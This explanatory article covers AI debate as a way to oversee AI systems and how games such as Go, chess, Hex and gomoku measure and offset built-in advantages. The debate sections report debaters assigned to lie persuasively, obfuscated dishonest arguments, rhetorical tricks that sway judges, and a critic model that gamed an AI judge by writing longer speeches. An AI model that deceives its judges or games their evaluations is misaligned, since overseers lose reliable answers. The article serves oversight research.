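# Handicaps in AI Debate: Correcting an Advantage for Truth or for Lying

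## AI debate and the advantages a side can have

AI debate is a protocol in which two AI systems argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, who picks a winner. It is meant to help people oversee AI systems by rewarding good answers, even when people cannot check those answers unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that each debater would expose the other's errors in order to win, and that the judge would recognise an error once it was pointed out, even if the judge could not have found it alone.

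A debate can favour one side for reasons unrelated to who is right. One debater may speak last, or have an answer that sounds better. In Go, the player who moves first has an advantage, so the second player receives extra points, known as komi. Irving and colleagues listed komi among the possible remedies for such advantages in debate.

### The debate game

In its simplest form the game has five steps:

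1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses (the game is zero-sum), so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge also needs an instruction for deciding who wins, such as choosing the debater who "said the most useful true thing". The full game is needed only in training. Afterwards, a user can ask a question and stop at the second step, when the answer is given.

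One example of a debate starts with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali is warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, a flaw the judge had not thought of. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind.

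The debaters follow one line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches or the weather in February. A debater who abandons that line loses. If Alice had answered Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska. The full justification for an answer may be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate stays short because the judge sees only one path through it. The paper compares this to an amateur watching two strong Go players. The amateur cannot evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, which is some evidence about who played better.

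### The central claim

All of this rests on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". One of its mathematical examples shows why someone might believe this. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to 2 to the power 40, which is about a trillion, and the judge can only add, subtract and test one number for primality. Alice must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which implies a count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these counts is false too. Bob points to that half, and Alice has to split it again. She therefore has to defend a false count in every round, while Bob only has to point it out. After forty rounds, the dispute is about a single number, which the judge tests.

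Irving and colleagues generalise this. If both debaters play perfectly and the judge can carry out any efficient computation, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it takes. They call the result an analogy, in which the judge has limited powers but never makes a mistake and the debaters have unlimited computing power. They write that whether the central claim is true in any particular setting is an empirical question, and they discuss at length how it could be false. For instance, judges might believe whatever they already wanted to believe, or be unable to follow a long debate.

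Both parts of the claim have since run into difficulties. In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which half is wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes obfuscated arguments as a major obstacle for the theory. A debater can sometimes easily produce a dishonest argument that the opponent can't efficiently refute, because neither of them can efficiently locate the flaw.

The judge is the other weak point. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, generated 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of them, they rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. Sometimes the rewritten side accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Across 369 participants, the rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage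 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), which shows that people's verdicts in a debate respond to things other than the truth. The study used only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric. The result also doesn't settle whether truth would win if both debaters used such tricks.

### Why experiments assign one side to lie

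In the original game, neither debater has to lie, and both may defend the same true answer. Irving and colleagues count this as a strength because the designers avoid explicitly training a system to deceive. They hope training ends in an equilibrium (a state in which neither debater could gain by changing strategy alone) where both tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

If both debaters tell the truth, an experimenter can't learn from the debate whether a lie would have worked. Human debaters may also be honest out of habit rather than because honesty wins. The 2018 experiments therefore assign one debater to be honest and the other to lie. If the honest debater beats every possible liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to play the game perfectly would become honest. An experiment can't establish that the honest debater beats every liar, because it tests only some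 of them and a better one might win.

Most later experiments also take questions with known answers and assign the correct answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tests "open debate", where one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and its opponent defends the alternative. This is closer to real use, where nobody knows beforehand which side is right.

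In this literature, the honest debater is the side assigned the correct answer, and the deceptive debater is the side assigned a wrong one, though a system's beliefs may not match its assignment. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, object that lying properly means defending what one believes to be false. A debater who sincerely believes the wrong answer might argue for it just as well as its opponent argues for the right one. They measured language models' opinions on moral and other subjective questions, then had the models debate. The models persuaded the judge more often when defending the side they already favoured. An experiment that assigns answers may therefore mix the advantage of being right with the advantage of believing what one says.

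### Self-play and consultancy

Debate depends on roughly equal debaters. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies he cannot refute. The usual answer is self-play, in which a system trains by competing against copies of itself. The opponent improves whenever the system does, so the contest stays close as the task gets harder. AlphaZero learned Go and chess this way.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, applied the idea to questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. They trained a language model on debates it had generated, rewarding speeches that raised the judge's confidence in the speaker's side. They did not tell the model which answers were correct. Judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer, still rose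 by 4 percentage points. When debaters are assigned their answers, judge accuracy is also the honest debater's win rate.

Researchers measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer and no opponent replies. The judge can usually ask questions. Experimenters have the consultant argue for the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Consultancy imitates a bad case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's outputs. In this bad case, the raters see only one side's persuasive argument and cannot tell whether it is right.

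*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced this baseline. With human debaters and consultants, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and consultants arguing for a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters on a similar reading task. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% with no help.

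Beating consultancy is a fairly easy test, as Kenton and colleagues point out, because the consultant is wrong half the time by design. A harder test is whether judges do better than they would alone. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people for their answers before and after debate or consultancy. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same. For AI judges weaker than the debaters, the results were mixed, and in some settings debate made the judge less accurate.

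### Three advantages

A win rate alone does not explain why a side won. Three separate advantages can produce the same number.

The order effect is the change in a side's chance of winning caused by when it speaks. For example, when two children take turns explaining a broken window to a parent, the second can answer the first's account, but the first gets no reply if the parent decides straight afterwards. By convention, the order effect is positive when it favours the second speaker, as it does here. It could also favour the first speaker, since people tend to cling to the first version they hear, and Irving and colleagues left the direction open. In their debates on subjective questions, Carro and colleagues found a significant advantage for the second debater when the debaters took turns.

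The answer effect comes from which answer a side defends, whether or not that answer is true. In school debates, for example, some motions are easier to oppose than to propose. In an extreme case from Parlance 2025's *Motion Statistics*, the results page of a debating tournament, the opposition won all ten debates on a motion that India should invest heavily in local sports over global ones. If the sides had even chances, one side or the other would win all ten about once in 500 tries. Another motion in the same round split six to seven, so the format is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

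In AI debates too, some answers are easier to defend than others. In the first experiment on the method, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing a few of its pixels to a judge who could not see the rest. According to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *AI safety via debate* (2018), successful lies tended to be claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The rules may have caused this. Debaters could reveal only the digit's bright pixels, not the black background, so an honest debater could not show a gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

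The honesty effect, which the central claim is about, is the advantage of defending the truth once order and answer effects are removed. It is negative if the game favours lying. Suppose the police separately question two friends about an evening they say they spent together. Each can rely on memory if the story is true, but otherwise each has to invent details, which may clash. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, a literature review, cites an experiment in which lying pairs agreed less than truthful pairs, though only on questions they had not prepared for.

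An advantage of this kind helps little if the judge doesn't notice it. In *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018) found that interviewers who asked unexpected questions still did no better than chance at telling liars from truth-tellers.

The three advantages are easy to confuse. If the honest debater wins 70% of debates but always speaks last, the result might come from arguing for the truth, speaking last, or both. Swapping the speaking order would show how much comes from speaking last. The effects of honesty and of the particular answer are harder to separate, because the correct answer to a given question never changes. A debater who switches to defending it gets the advantage of the truth along with whatever else makes that answer easy to defend.

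### Handicaps

A handicap is a change in rules, resources or scoring that offsets one side's advantage. Games use handicaps to offset either an advantage built into the game or a difference in skill between the players. The rules of the American Go Association, AGA (1991), include both kinds. Komi compensates for the advantage of moving first between players of equal strength, and a separate rule gives a weaker player extra stones on the board. Komi would be needed even if a player faced an exact twin, while the extra stones become unnecessary once the weaker player catches up. Golf handicaps also offset differences in skill. They track each golfer's demonstrated ability so that, in the words of USGA's *1.1 Purpose of the World Handicap System*, anyone can compete "on a fair and equitable basis".

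Self-play removes most of the skill difference in AI debate, since both debaters are the same model, but it doesn't remove built-in advantages. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model in two roles: a generator that solved mathematics problems and a critic that argued the solutions were wrong. In early runs, the critic's speeches grew longer and longer, and it won on almost every problem, because the AI judge favoured length. As a result, almost nothing could be learned about the solutions from the judge's verdicts. Limiting the critic to 150 words restored the balance, but sometimes cut off a criticism that needed more room.

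That handicap took away an advantage unrelated to the truth, but an earlier one worked against the honest side. In 2018 OpenAI staff played an informal game in which two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and the honest player tended to win. Inventing a detailed lie takes effort, so they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to "make it fair to the liar", as OpenAI put it. The limit made the game better but presumably made the judge less reliable.

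The overseer of an AI debate wants the truthful side to win, unlike a game designer, who wants both players to have even chances. If the honest debater wins only half the time, the result is no more useful to the overseer than a coin toss.

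## How game designers measure a built-in advantage

A designer can test whether a game favours one side by having well-matched players play it many times and counting each side's wins. Go has one of the longest such records. Black moves first, and Go organisations have several times raised komi, the points White receives for moving second, after counting how often Black won.

### Komi since the 1920s

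Until the 1920s, White received nothing for moving second. The Hisekai, a short-lived Japanese organisation founded in 1922, gave White 4.5 points, while other early values were as low as 2.5. The half point prevents tied scores. Komi became usual in professional tournaments around 1950, and in 1955 the Oza, a Japanese title tournament, raised komi from 4.5 points to 5.5.

Black still won more often than White, even with komi. The Nihon Ki-in, Japan's main professional association, had a database of all known professional results from 1960 to 1995. According to its *History of Topics 2000* (2000), Black won 54.8% of the 102,158 games overall and 53.4% of the 71,282 games with komi, so Black won about 58% of the games without komi. The advantage of moving first without komi may have been larger than that, because the stronger player often takes White in those games.

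In 2000 Korea was already switching to a komi of 6.5 points, but the Nihon Ki-in had no interest in following. Two years later its directors voted for 6.5. The main reason, according to the Nihon Ki-in's *History of Topics 2002* (2002), was a survey of about 15,000 games from 1996 to 2001, in which Black won 51.86%. China had gone straight from 5.5 points to 7.5 in the spring of 2002. Under Chinese scoring, the winning margin on a full-sized board is almost always an odd number, so a komi of 6.5 nearly always produces the same winner as 5.5.

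The new Japanese komi took effect in November 2002. Black's win rate was 51.6% after 688 games, hardly lower than before, but Nihon Ki-in's *History of Topics 2003* (2003) reported a rate of 50.37% after 1,874 games and concluded that the change had restored the balance. Nihon Ki-in's *History of Topics 2005* (2005) reported that White had won 49.48% of 1,042 games that year, and judged that the reform seemed to have achieved its goal. *The size of komi*, a forum thread started by sorin, includes a much larger count of 58,559 Japanese games up to 2017.

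| Japanese professional games | Komi | Number of games | Black's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1995 | None | 30,876 | About 58% | 57–59% |
| 1960–1995 | Mostly 4.5 or 5.5 | 71,282 | 53.4% | 53.0–53.8% |
| 1996–2001 | 5.5 | About 15,000 | 51.86% | 51.1–52.7% |
| November 2002 to March 2003 | 6.5 | 688 | 51.6% | 47.9–55.3% |
| November 2002 to mid-2003 | 6.5 | 1,874 | 50.37% | 48.1–52.6% |
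| January to July 2005 | 6.5 | 1,042 | 50.52% | 47.5–53.6% |
| 2003–2017 | 6.5 | 58,559 | 50.65% | 50.2–51.1% |

### How many games it takes

The intervals in the table account for chance. When two sides are nearly even, a 95% interval extends about 98/√n percentage points either side of the observed win rate, where n is the number of games. For the 15,000 games behind the Japanese reform, the margin is 0.8 points. If the game were even, fewer than one in 100,000 surveys of that size would show a win rate as lopsided as 51.86%.

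The advantage was real but small. Black's win rate before rounding was 51.855%, which is a log-odds of ln(0.51855/0.48145), or 0.074. Separate advantages can be added on the log-odds scale. Multiplying Black's log-odds by 400/ln 10, about 174, gives an advantage of about 13 points on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

Small advantages take many games to detect. An interval around 51.855% excludes 50% only when 98/√n is less than 1.855, which takes about 2,800 games. A designer planning a survey would want more games than that, because if Black's true win rate were 51.855%, about half of all 2,800-game surveys would show a lower rate by chance and miss the advantage. With about 5,700 games, the chance of detecting it rises to 80%.

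By this standard, the Nihon Ki-in declared success too early. After 1,874 games, the interval still included the old win rate of 51.86%. The long count is better evidence that the reform worked, because it puts Black's win rate 1.2 percentage points below the old one, with a remaining advantage of about 4.5 Elo points. The yearly figures in that count range from 49.3% to 52.0%, but a constant rate of 50.65% would produce about as much variation by chance. The Nihon Ki-in raised the question of going back to 5.5 points when White won 50.48% of the 4,208 games in 2018, but the margin of error on one year's games was 1.5 percentage points, about three times White's lead over 50%.

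The same arithmetic applies to AI debate. If speaking second raised a debater's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, an experimenter would need almost 400 debates before the interval excluded 50%. Detecting an increase to 52% would take about 2,400. Both figures assume that the debates are independent, so an experimenter who repeated debates on the same few questions would need more.

Even a large sample can mismeasure an advantage if its games aren't representative. In 1967 the statistician Arthur Stevens found that White scored 59.1% in 56,972 master-level chess games, well above the 53% to 56% in most other surveys. He had collected the games from chess magazines, which print only selected games. In Go, Black won 52.4% of all 3,941 professional games in the Nihon Ki-in's data for 1995, but only 50.3% of the 779 with recorded moves. That gap could be due to chance, but it could also be due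 to selection, because important games are more likely to be recorded.

### Separating the first move from the players

A raw win rate measures the advantage of moving first only if the players on both sides are equally strong on average. If stronger players tend to take White, the win rate mixes their skill with the effect of the colour. Rating models separate the two by estimating skill and the effect of colour together.

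The standard model, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each player a strength, θ. The log-odds that player i beats player j is the difference between their strengths. In 1977 Davidson and Beaver added a term for the order of play. For chess, where White moves first, Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, writes it as:

log-odds that i beats j = θᵢ − θⱼ + (α/2)x

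Here x is 1 if player i has White and −1 if player i has Black, so switching from Black to White raises a player's log-odds by α.

Suppose one player beats another in 70% of their games with White and 60% with Black, with no draws. The log-odds of winning are 0.85 and 0.41. Their average, 0.63, is the difference in strength, about 109 Elo points. Half the gap between the two log-odds, 0.22, is the advantage of having White, about 38 Elo points. Between equal players, White would win 55.5% of games. If the stronger player had always had White, we would have only the 70% figure, and we couldn't work out how much of it came from skill.

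The order term also applies outside games. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model and its extensions* gives the example of taste tests, where people may prefer a sample simply because they tried it first.

The basic model assumes that moving first helps every player equally, which may be false. *Komi and winrate statistics* (2025), a forum thread about professional Go, gives the example of Choi Jeong, who wins over 70% of her games as Black but only around 60% as White. Lee Sedol won 67% to 68% with either colour. With enough games, a model can give each player a separate strength for each colour, just as it can rate a sports team separately at home and away.

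### White's advantage in chess

Chess has no komi, so its records show the first-move advantage uncorrected. In a database of 739,769 games in 2015, White won 37.5%, Black won 27.6%, and 34.9% were draws. Counting a draw as half a win, White scored 54.95%, equivalent to a rating advantage of about 35 Elo points. The statistician Jeff Sonas also got about 35 points from 266,000 games played between 1994 and 2001. White's advantage in chess is nearly three times the advantage Black had in Japanese Go before the 2002 reform.

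Draws make the advantage harder to describe with one number. András Adorján, a grandmaster who argued that people exaggerate White's advantage, commissioned a comparison of games between players with similar ratings. White scored 53.1% among players rated below 2100 and 55.7% among those rated 2700 or above. But draws, which pull the score towards 50%, made up 32% of games in the lower group and 58% in the higher one. When draws are excluded, White won about 55% of games in the lower group and about 64% in the higher one.

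Rating models can treat a draw as a third outcome. In the model Davidson proposed in 1970, one parameter sets how common draws are without changing the ratio of wins to losses. Under this model, equally matched players draw equally often at every skill level, which is not true of chess. Glickman examined 19,453 games from international master tournaments, all between players rated within 200 points of each other, and found that draws clearly became more common as the players' average rating rose. He found weaker evidence that White's share of the 11,802 decisive games also rose with average rating, perhaps because masters cover a narrower range of skill than Adorján's players. Glickman's model lets both the draw rate and White's advantage change with the average strength of the two players.

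At the highest level, the two ways of measuring the advantage give very different results. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, observes that as chess programs improve, decisive games become very rare, but White wins nearly all of them. White's score therefore approaches 50% while the share of decisive games it wins approaches 100%.

### Measuring with engines

Records of human games accumulate slowly, and none exist for a rule that nobody has played. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) used self-play instead in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*. They trained AlphaZero from scratch on ordinary chess and on nine variants, each with a small rule change. Under each set of rules, AlphaZero played itself in 10,000 games at one second per move and 1,000 games at one minute per move. Because AlphaZero tends to repeat the same games under fixed conditions, they chose each side's first ten moves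 partly at random, favouring the moves it had examined most.

| Rules | White's score, 1 second per move | White's score, 1 minute per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| Pawns can also move backwards | 51.1% | 50.1% |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 53.0% | 51.1% |
| No castling | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Pawns can always advance two squares ("Torpedo") | 56.8% | 54.0% |

To compare two variants, the researchers estimated the probability that one truly favoured White more than the other. They started by treating every mix of wins, draws and losses as equally likely, then updated on the game results. They sampled many possible pairs of true rates from the updated estimates and counted how often White's score was higher in the first variant. The four variants with the fewest draws also favoured White most.

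More thinking time produced more draws under every set of rules and brought White's score closer to 50%. White scored 50.8% in AlphaZero's games of ordinary chess, well below the roughly 55% in human games. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the ranking of the variants might carry over to people, but they had no human games to check this. Individual openings can also differ greatly from the average over many games. The King's Gambit, an opening in which White offers a pawn, gave Black a substantial advantage under all the rules the researchers tried it with.

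In Go, a program can estimate the advantage in points, for example by finding how much komi would make a position even. *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, a discussion about the Go program KataGo, explains that passing on the first move should lose 13 to 15 points on this measure. The player who passes gives up the first-move advantage and the opponent gains it, so the loss is twice the fair komi. Fair komi is therefore between 6.5 and 7.5 points.

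The Japanese win rates suggest a similar value. Black won 51.86% of games at 5.5 points and 50.65% at 6.5, and a straight line through those two figures reaches 50% at about 7 points. This check is rough because the slope is uncertain and the players changed between the two surveys.

Fair komi varies with board size in no obvious pattern. *AI opinions on "fairest" komi by board size* gives KataGo's estimates under Chinese rules as 9 points on a 7×7 board, 10 on 8×8 and 7 on 9×9. Under Japanese rules, each is one point lower. KataGo's 7×7 estimate is confident but unproven. On the 8×8 board, White has some risky tactics that probably fail, according to KataGo's analysis, but if they work, fair komi could be several points lower.

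### Fair for perfect players and fair for real ones

*Komi needs correction on 9 x 9*, another forum discussion, distinguishes two meanings of fair komi. "Ideal" komi would produce a tie if both sides played perfectly. "Result-based" komi gives Black and White equal win rates in real games.

Suppose the ideal komi is 7. Perfect players would tie every game at 7 points, but Black would always win at 6.5 and White would always win at 7.5. People lose many points to mistakes, so half a point seldom decides the result, and both 6.5 and 7.5 give them fairly even chances. A small error in komi matters more when the players are better.

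Results at a komi of 7.5 points fit this. In 2017 Go4Go's *komi statistics*, from a database of professional games, showed Black winning 47.4% of 19,037 games, an advantage to White of about 18 Elo points. Fairbairn reports in *AI komi* that, at the same komi, the program Leela Zero gave Black only a 42.7% chance of winning at the start of the game, an advantage to White of about 51 Elo points.

An engine's estimate of a player's chance of winning can mislead when the player is human. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the top-ranked human player, played three games against KataGo with a handicap of two extra stones. The Chinese-language news site 华侨网, in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), reported that Shin began the deciding game with an 18.5-point lead and an estimated 99% chance of winning. He won the match 2–1, but most observers had expected him to lose because KataGo had beaten other professionals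 overwhelmingly at the same handicap. The 99% estimate applied to a player of KataGo's strength, and a human facing KataGo evidently had a much lower chance.

Nobody can calculate an ideal handicap for AI debate, because debate has no known perfect play and no score in points. Experimenters have to rely on the results of actual debates, which depend on the particular debaters and judge.

The best komi seems to vary with skill, even among professional Go players. In China, where komi is 7.5 points, *Komi and winrate statistics* reports that Black won about 54% of games in the third-tier league in 2025 and only 43.7% in the top league. This is the opposite of what one might expect, because weaker players should gain less from the first move, so a fixed komi should overcompensate White in their games. However, the top-league figure comes from only 254 games, and the third-tier records are incomplete.

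Japan has a weaker version of the same pattern. In the Nihon Ki-in's 2003 count, White won 52.55% of the 314 main-stage tournament games, while Black led in the preliminary rounds. *2020 statscast for Japan* (2021) has White ahead by 419 games to 384 outside the preliminaries, although Black won slightly more games overall. Even combined, the two sets of main-stage games are too few to rule out chance. In sorin's thread, Fairbairn also reports that Black wins over 56% of games with very short time limits, which is puzzling because players presumably make more mistakes when they hurry.

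The mix of players can therefore change the measured advantage even when the rules stay the same. According to *Komi and winrate statistics*, Black's win rate in Chinese professional games rose from 49.1% in 2021 to 53.4% in 2024. The first explanation in the thread is that professionals had used AI to get better at playing Black. A later post attributes the 2024 figure almost entirely to games in the lower leagues. Black won only 48.1% of that year's top-league games, so a komi chosen to balance the overall figures would have made the top league less even.

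## How games correct an advantage

An organiser who sets komi has to know in advance how many points the first move is worth. Other corrections require less knowledge, and some require almost none, because the players' choices reveal the size of the advantage.

### Fixed points

The organiser needs to know both the size of the advantage and how much each point of komi changes the win rate. *PGD* (2022) describes a large dataset of professional Go games in which Black's win rate is 9 percentage points higher at a komi of 4.5 than at 7.5, or about 3 percentage points for each point of komi. The Japanese reform changed Black's win rate by only 1.2 percentage points. Professionals played most of their games with a komi of 4.5 decades ago, so part of the difference in the dataset may come from changes in the players.

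The correction also can't be more precise than the scoring allows. Black still wins 50.65% of Japanese games at 6.5 points. If one more point of komi lowered that by another 1.2 percentage points, White would lead by nearly as much as Black does now. A poster in sorin's thread makes the same argument against small corrections in the other direction. A komi of exactly 7, which New Zealand uses, is a smaller step but allows ties. Under Chinese scoring, the steps are larger still, at two points.

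### Playing both colours

If the players can meet twice, each can take each side once. The organiser then doesn't need to know how large the advantage is, or even which side has it. In TCEC, a championship for chess programs, an organiser picks the opening moves, and the two programs play the same opening twice, swapping sides. An opening can therefore favour White heavily without favouring either program. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) gives a draw rate of 47% for that season's final.

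Swapping sides cancels the advantage over a pair of games but leaves it in each game. If the advantage is so large that White always wins, every pair ends 1–1 regardless of who plays better. Swapping also takes twice as many games.

Brams and Ismail (2021), in *Fairer Chess*, propose changing the order of moves so that one game is enough. White would move once, then Black twice, then White twice, and then the players would alternate as usual. White would sometimes be behind in the number of moves made, whereas in ordinary chess White is always level or ahead. This change assumes that being ahead in moves gives White its advantage. They support the proposal with an analysis of four common first moves rather than with game results.

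### Restricting the first player's moves

In gomoku, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and the first to get five in a row wins. Black moves first, and in 1994 the computer scientist Victor Allis proved that Black can always win on the standard 15×15 board.

Organisers had already tried to weaken Black by restricting the opening. At the world championships of 1989 and 1991, Black had to play the first stone in the centre and the second at least three intersections away from it. Black still won 67% of the games. Renju, a close relative of gomoku, restricts Black throughout the game. For example, Black may not make a move that creates two open rows of three at once, which is one of the main ways to force a win.

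A designer choosing such restrictions has to know which moves are too strong, and that knowledge goes out of date. The rule that renju's world championships used from 1996 to 2007 left top players with very few balanced openings. As players and computers analysed those openings further, the international federation had to replace the rule.

### The pie rule

When two people share a pie, one can cut it and the other can choose a piece. The person cutting expects to be left with the smaller piece, so they cut as evenly as they can. In games that use this rule, one player makes the first move and the other then chooses which side to play.

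Hex is the best-known example. Each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board with a chain of stones. *On the Complexity of Connection Games* (2016) explains that the first player can always win on a board of any size. John Nash proved this by supposing that the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could then place a stone anywhere and follow that strategy as if they were second. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player would win too, which is a contradiction. Since Hex can't end in a draw, one player must have a winning strategy, and it must be the first.

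The proof shows that the game is unfair between perfect players, though it doesn't show how to win. Competitions therefore typically use the pie rule, according to *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025). If a player opens in a very strong spot, the opponent will take over that stone, so players look for an opening that is neither too strong nor too weak.

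The same method can set komi. Suppose Alice and Bob are equally good players, and Alice names a komi before Bob chooses his colour. Suppose also that the fair komi is 7 and that each point above or below it changes Black's chance of winning by 3 percentage points. A tie counts as half a win.

| Komi Alice names | Black's chance | Bob's choice | Alice's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | Black | 44% |
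| 6 | 53% | Black | 47% |
| 7 | 50% | Either | 50% |
| 8 | 47% | White | 47% |
| 9 | 44% | White | 44% |

Alice does best by naming 7, because if she named a komi that favoured one colour, Bob would take that colour. The organiser learns the fair komi from her choice without studying any games.

If Alice is the better player, she still names 7, and she might then win 60% of games with either colour, because the pie rule removes the advantage of colour but not of skill.

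### When one player judges better

The method works less well if Alice doesn't know the fair komi. Suppose they play on an unfamiliar board size, where she thinks that 5, 7 and 9 are equally likely to be fair. Bob has studied the board and knows which is fair. Alice's best choice is still 7. If the fair komi is 5, White is favoured at 7, so Bob takes White and wins 56% of the time. If it is 9, he takes Black and also wins 56% of the time. If it is 7, their chances are even. On average, Bob wins 54% of the time because he judges the position better, even though he plays no better.

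If Bob names the komi instead, Alice can protect herself by tossing a coin to choose her colour. She then gets the better side half the time, whatever number he names. The player who knows more should therefore name the komi.

In *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships*, Landeo and Spier (2013) reach the same conclusion about business partners who separate. Under a "shotgun" clause, one partner names a price and the other must buy or sell at that price. The US judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that this "keeps the first mover honest". In one of the paper's examples, the firm is worth between $400 and $1,000, plus $200 once it has a single owner, and only one partner knows the exact value. If the uninformed partner names the price, the best price for that partner is $450. The informed partner then buys when the firm is worth more than average and sells when it is worth less, and gets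 $525 on average, while the uninformed partner gets $375. If the informed partner names the price, each gets $450 on average.

They also ran an experiment with 36 students, paid in tokens. When the informed partner had to name the price, the uninformed partner earned 453 tokens on average. When either partner could name it or wait, the uninformed partner earned 389, and in 24% of cases neither named a price, so they lost the gain from separating. Even when the informed partner had to name the price, only 28% of the splits were exactly equal, so real players don't follow the theory closely.

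Gomoku has a version of this problem, because the player who sets up the opening may have studied the position beforehand. Since 2009 its world championships have used a rule called Swap2. The first player places two black stones and one white stone. The second can take Black, take White and add a stone, or add one stone of each colour and let the first player choose a colour. The last option leads to a position that the first player may not have prepared. Black now wins around 52% of games, compared with 67% under the old restrictions.

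Renju players use a more elaborate rule. Renju News' *First Super Taraguchi-10 Tournament on Renju Caffe* describes how it limits the second, third and fourth stones to increasingly large squares in the middle of the board and lets the opponent swap colours after each one. Black can then offer ten fifth moves, from which White chooses. A player writing in Renju News expects that correspondence players may need the rule in a few years if too many of their games under the current one end in draws.

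### Auctions for komi

In an auction, both players bid for the favoured side, so neither sets the handicap alone. In Go, the player who offers the higher komi takes Black. Deng and Qi (2009), in *Priority Right Auction for Komi Setting*, model this as one player buying the right to move first from the other, and assume that the players are equally strong.

In American football, a coin toss used to decide which team got the ball first in overtime, and the first team to score won. *Why you shouldn't use a toss for overtime* (Brams and Sanderson, 2013) reports that the team receiving the ball won nearly 60% of overtime games between 1994 and 2011. The league then stopped teams from winning with a field goal on the first drive, but the receiving team still won 16 of the next 24 overtime games that had a winner. That is too few games to tell whether the change helped.

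Brams and Sanderson would let the teams bid on where play starts. Suppose team A would be equally happy to attack from its own 20-yard line or to defend against an attack from its opponent's 20. For team B, that point is the 30-yard line. If both bid honestly, A bids lower and attacks from the average of the two bids, its own 25-yard line. For each team, this is five yards better than the starting point it was willing to accept.

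The teams can't both have gained, because anything that raises one team's chance of winning lowers the other's. If both judged the game correctly, they would make the same bid. Che and Hendershott (2007), in *How to Divide the Possession of a Football?*, prove that when the teams share the same correct estimates, an auction and the pie rule lead to the same starting line, and neither team gains from its role. The stronger team is still more likely to win. When each team knows something the other doesn't, the team that chooses does better on average than the team that names the line. A coin toss can decide who chooses, but luck then affects the result again. Che and Hendershott show that an auction is fairer in this case.

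Honest bidding isn't always a team's best option. If A had known that B would bid 30, it could have bid 29 and started half a yard short of the 30-yard line. Brams and Sanderson reply that A doesn't know B's bid, and if A bids too high, it ends up defending when it would much rather attack. They conclude that cautious teams will bid honestly.

Go players have used komi auctions on a small scale. In the forum discussion *Komi pie*, watchingo describes a club where one player names the komi in almost every game. Most players name a komi between 5.5 and 7.5, though some try 2.5 or 10 for fun. According to another post, the player who chooses a colour probably has an advantage, so the tournament rules must assign that role fairly.

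*1001 GoGoD games for your Coffee Break #58* (2013) describes an international match in which Shi Hongyi bid 6.5 points to take White and his opponent accepted at once. The post's author once entered a tournament with komi bidding, planning to offer only 5.5 points for Black and accept any higher offer. He won all three of his games, each as White. Three games are little evidence, but a patient bidder can gain an advantage if opponents offer too many points for Black.

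### Bidding clock time

Chess has no points to add, so organisers use the clock. In an "Armageddon" game, which breaks a tie, a draw counts as a win for Black, and Black gets less time in return. To fix both times fairly, an organiser has to know how often the players would draw. The Spectator's *Bidding one's time* (2023), a column by the grandmaster Luke McShane, gives five minutes for White and four for Black as a typical split, which McShane suspects is guesswork. At higher levels, where draws are more common, Black needs a larger time handicap.

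*Breaking Ties* reports the results of Armageddon games at Norway Chess, a tournament that has used them since 2019. White has won 101 of 194 games, or 52%, which is close to even, but the sample is small enough that the 95% interval runs from 45% to 59%. In 2025 White won about 64%.

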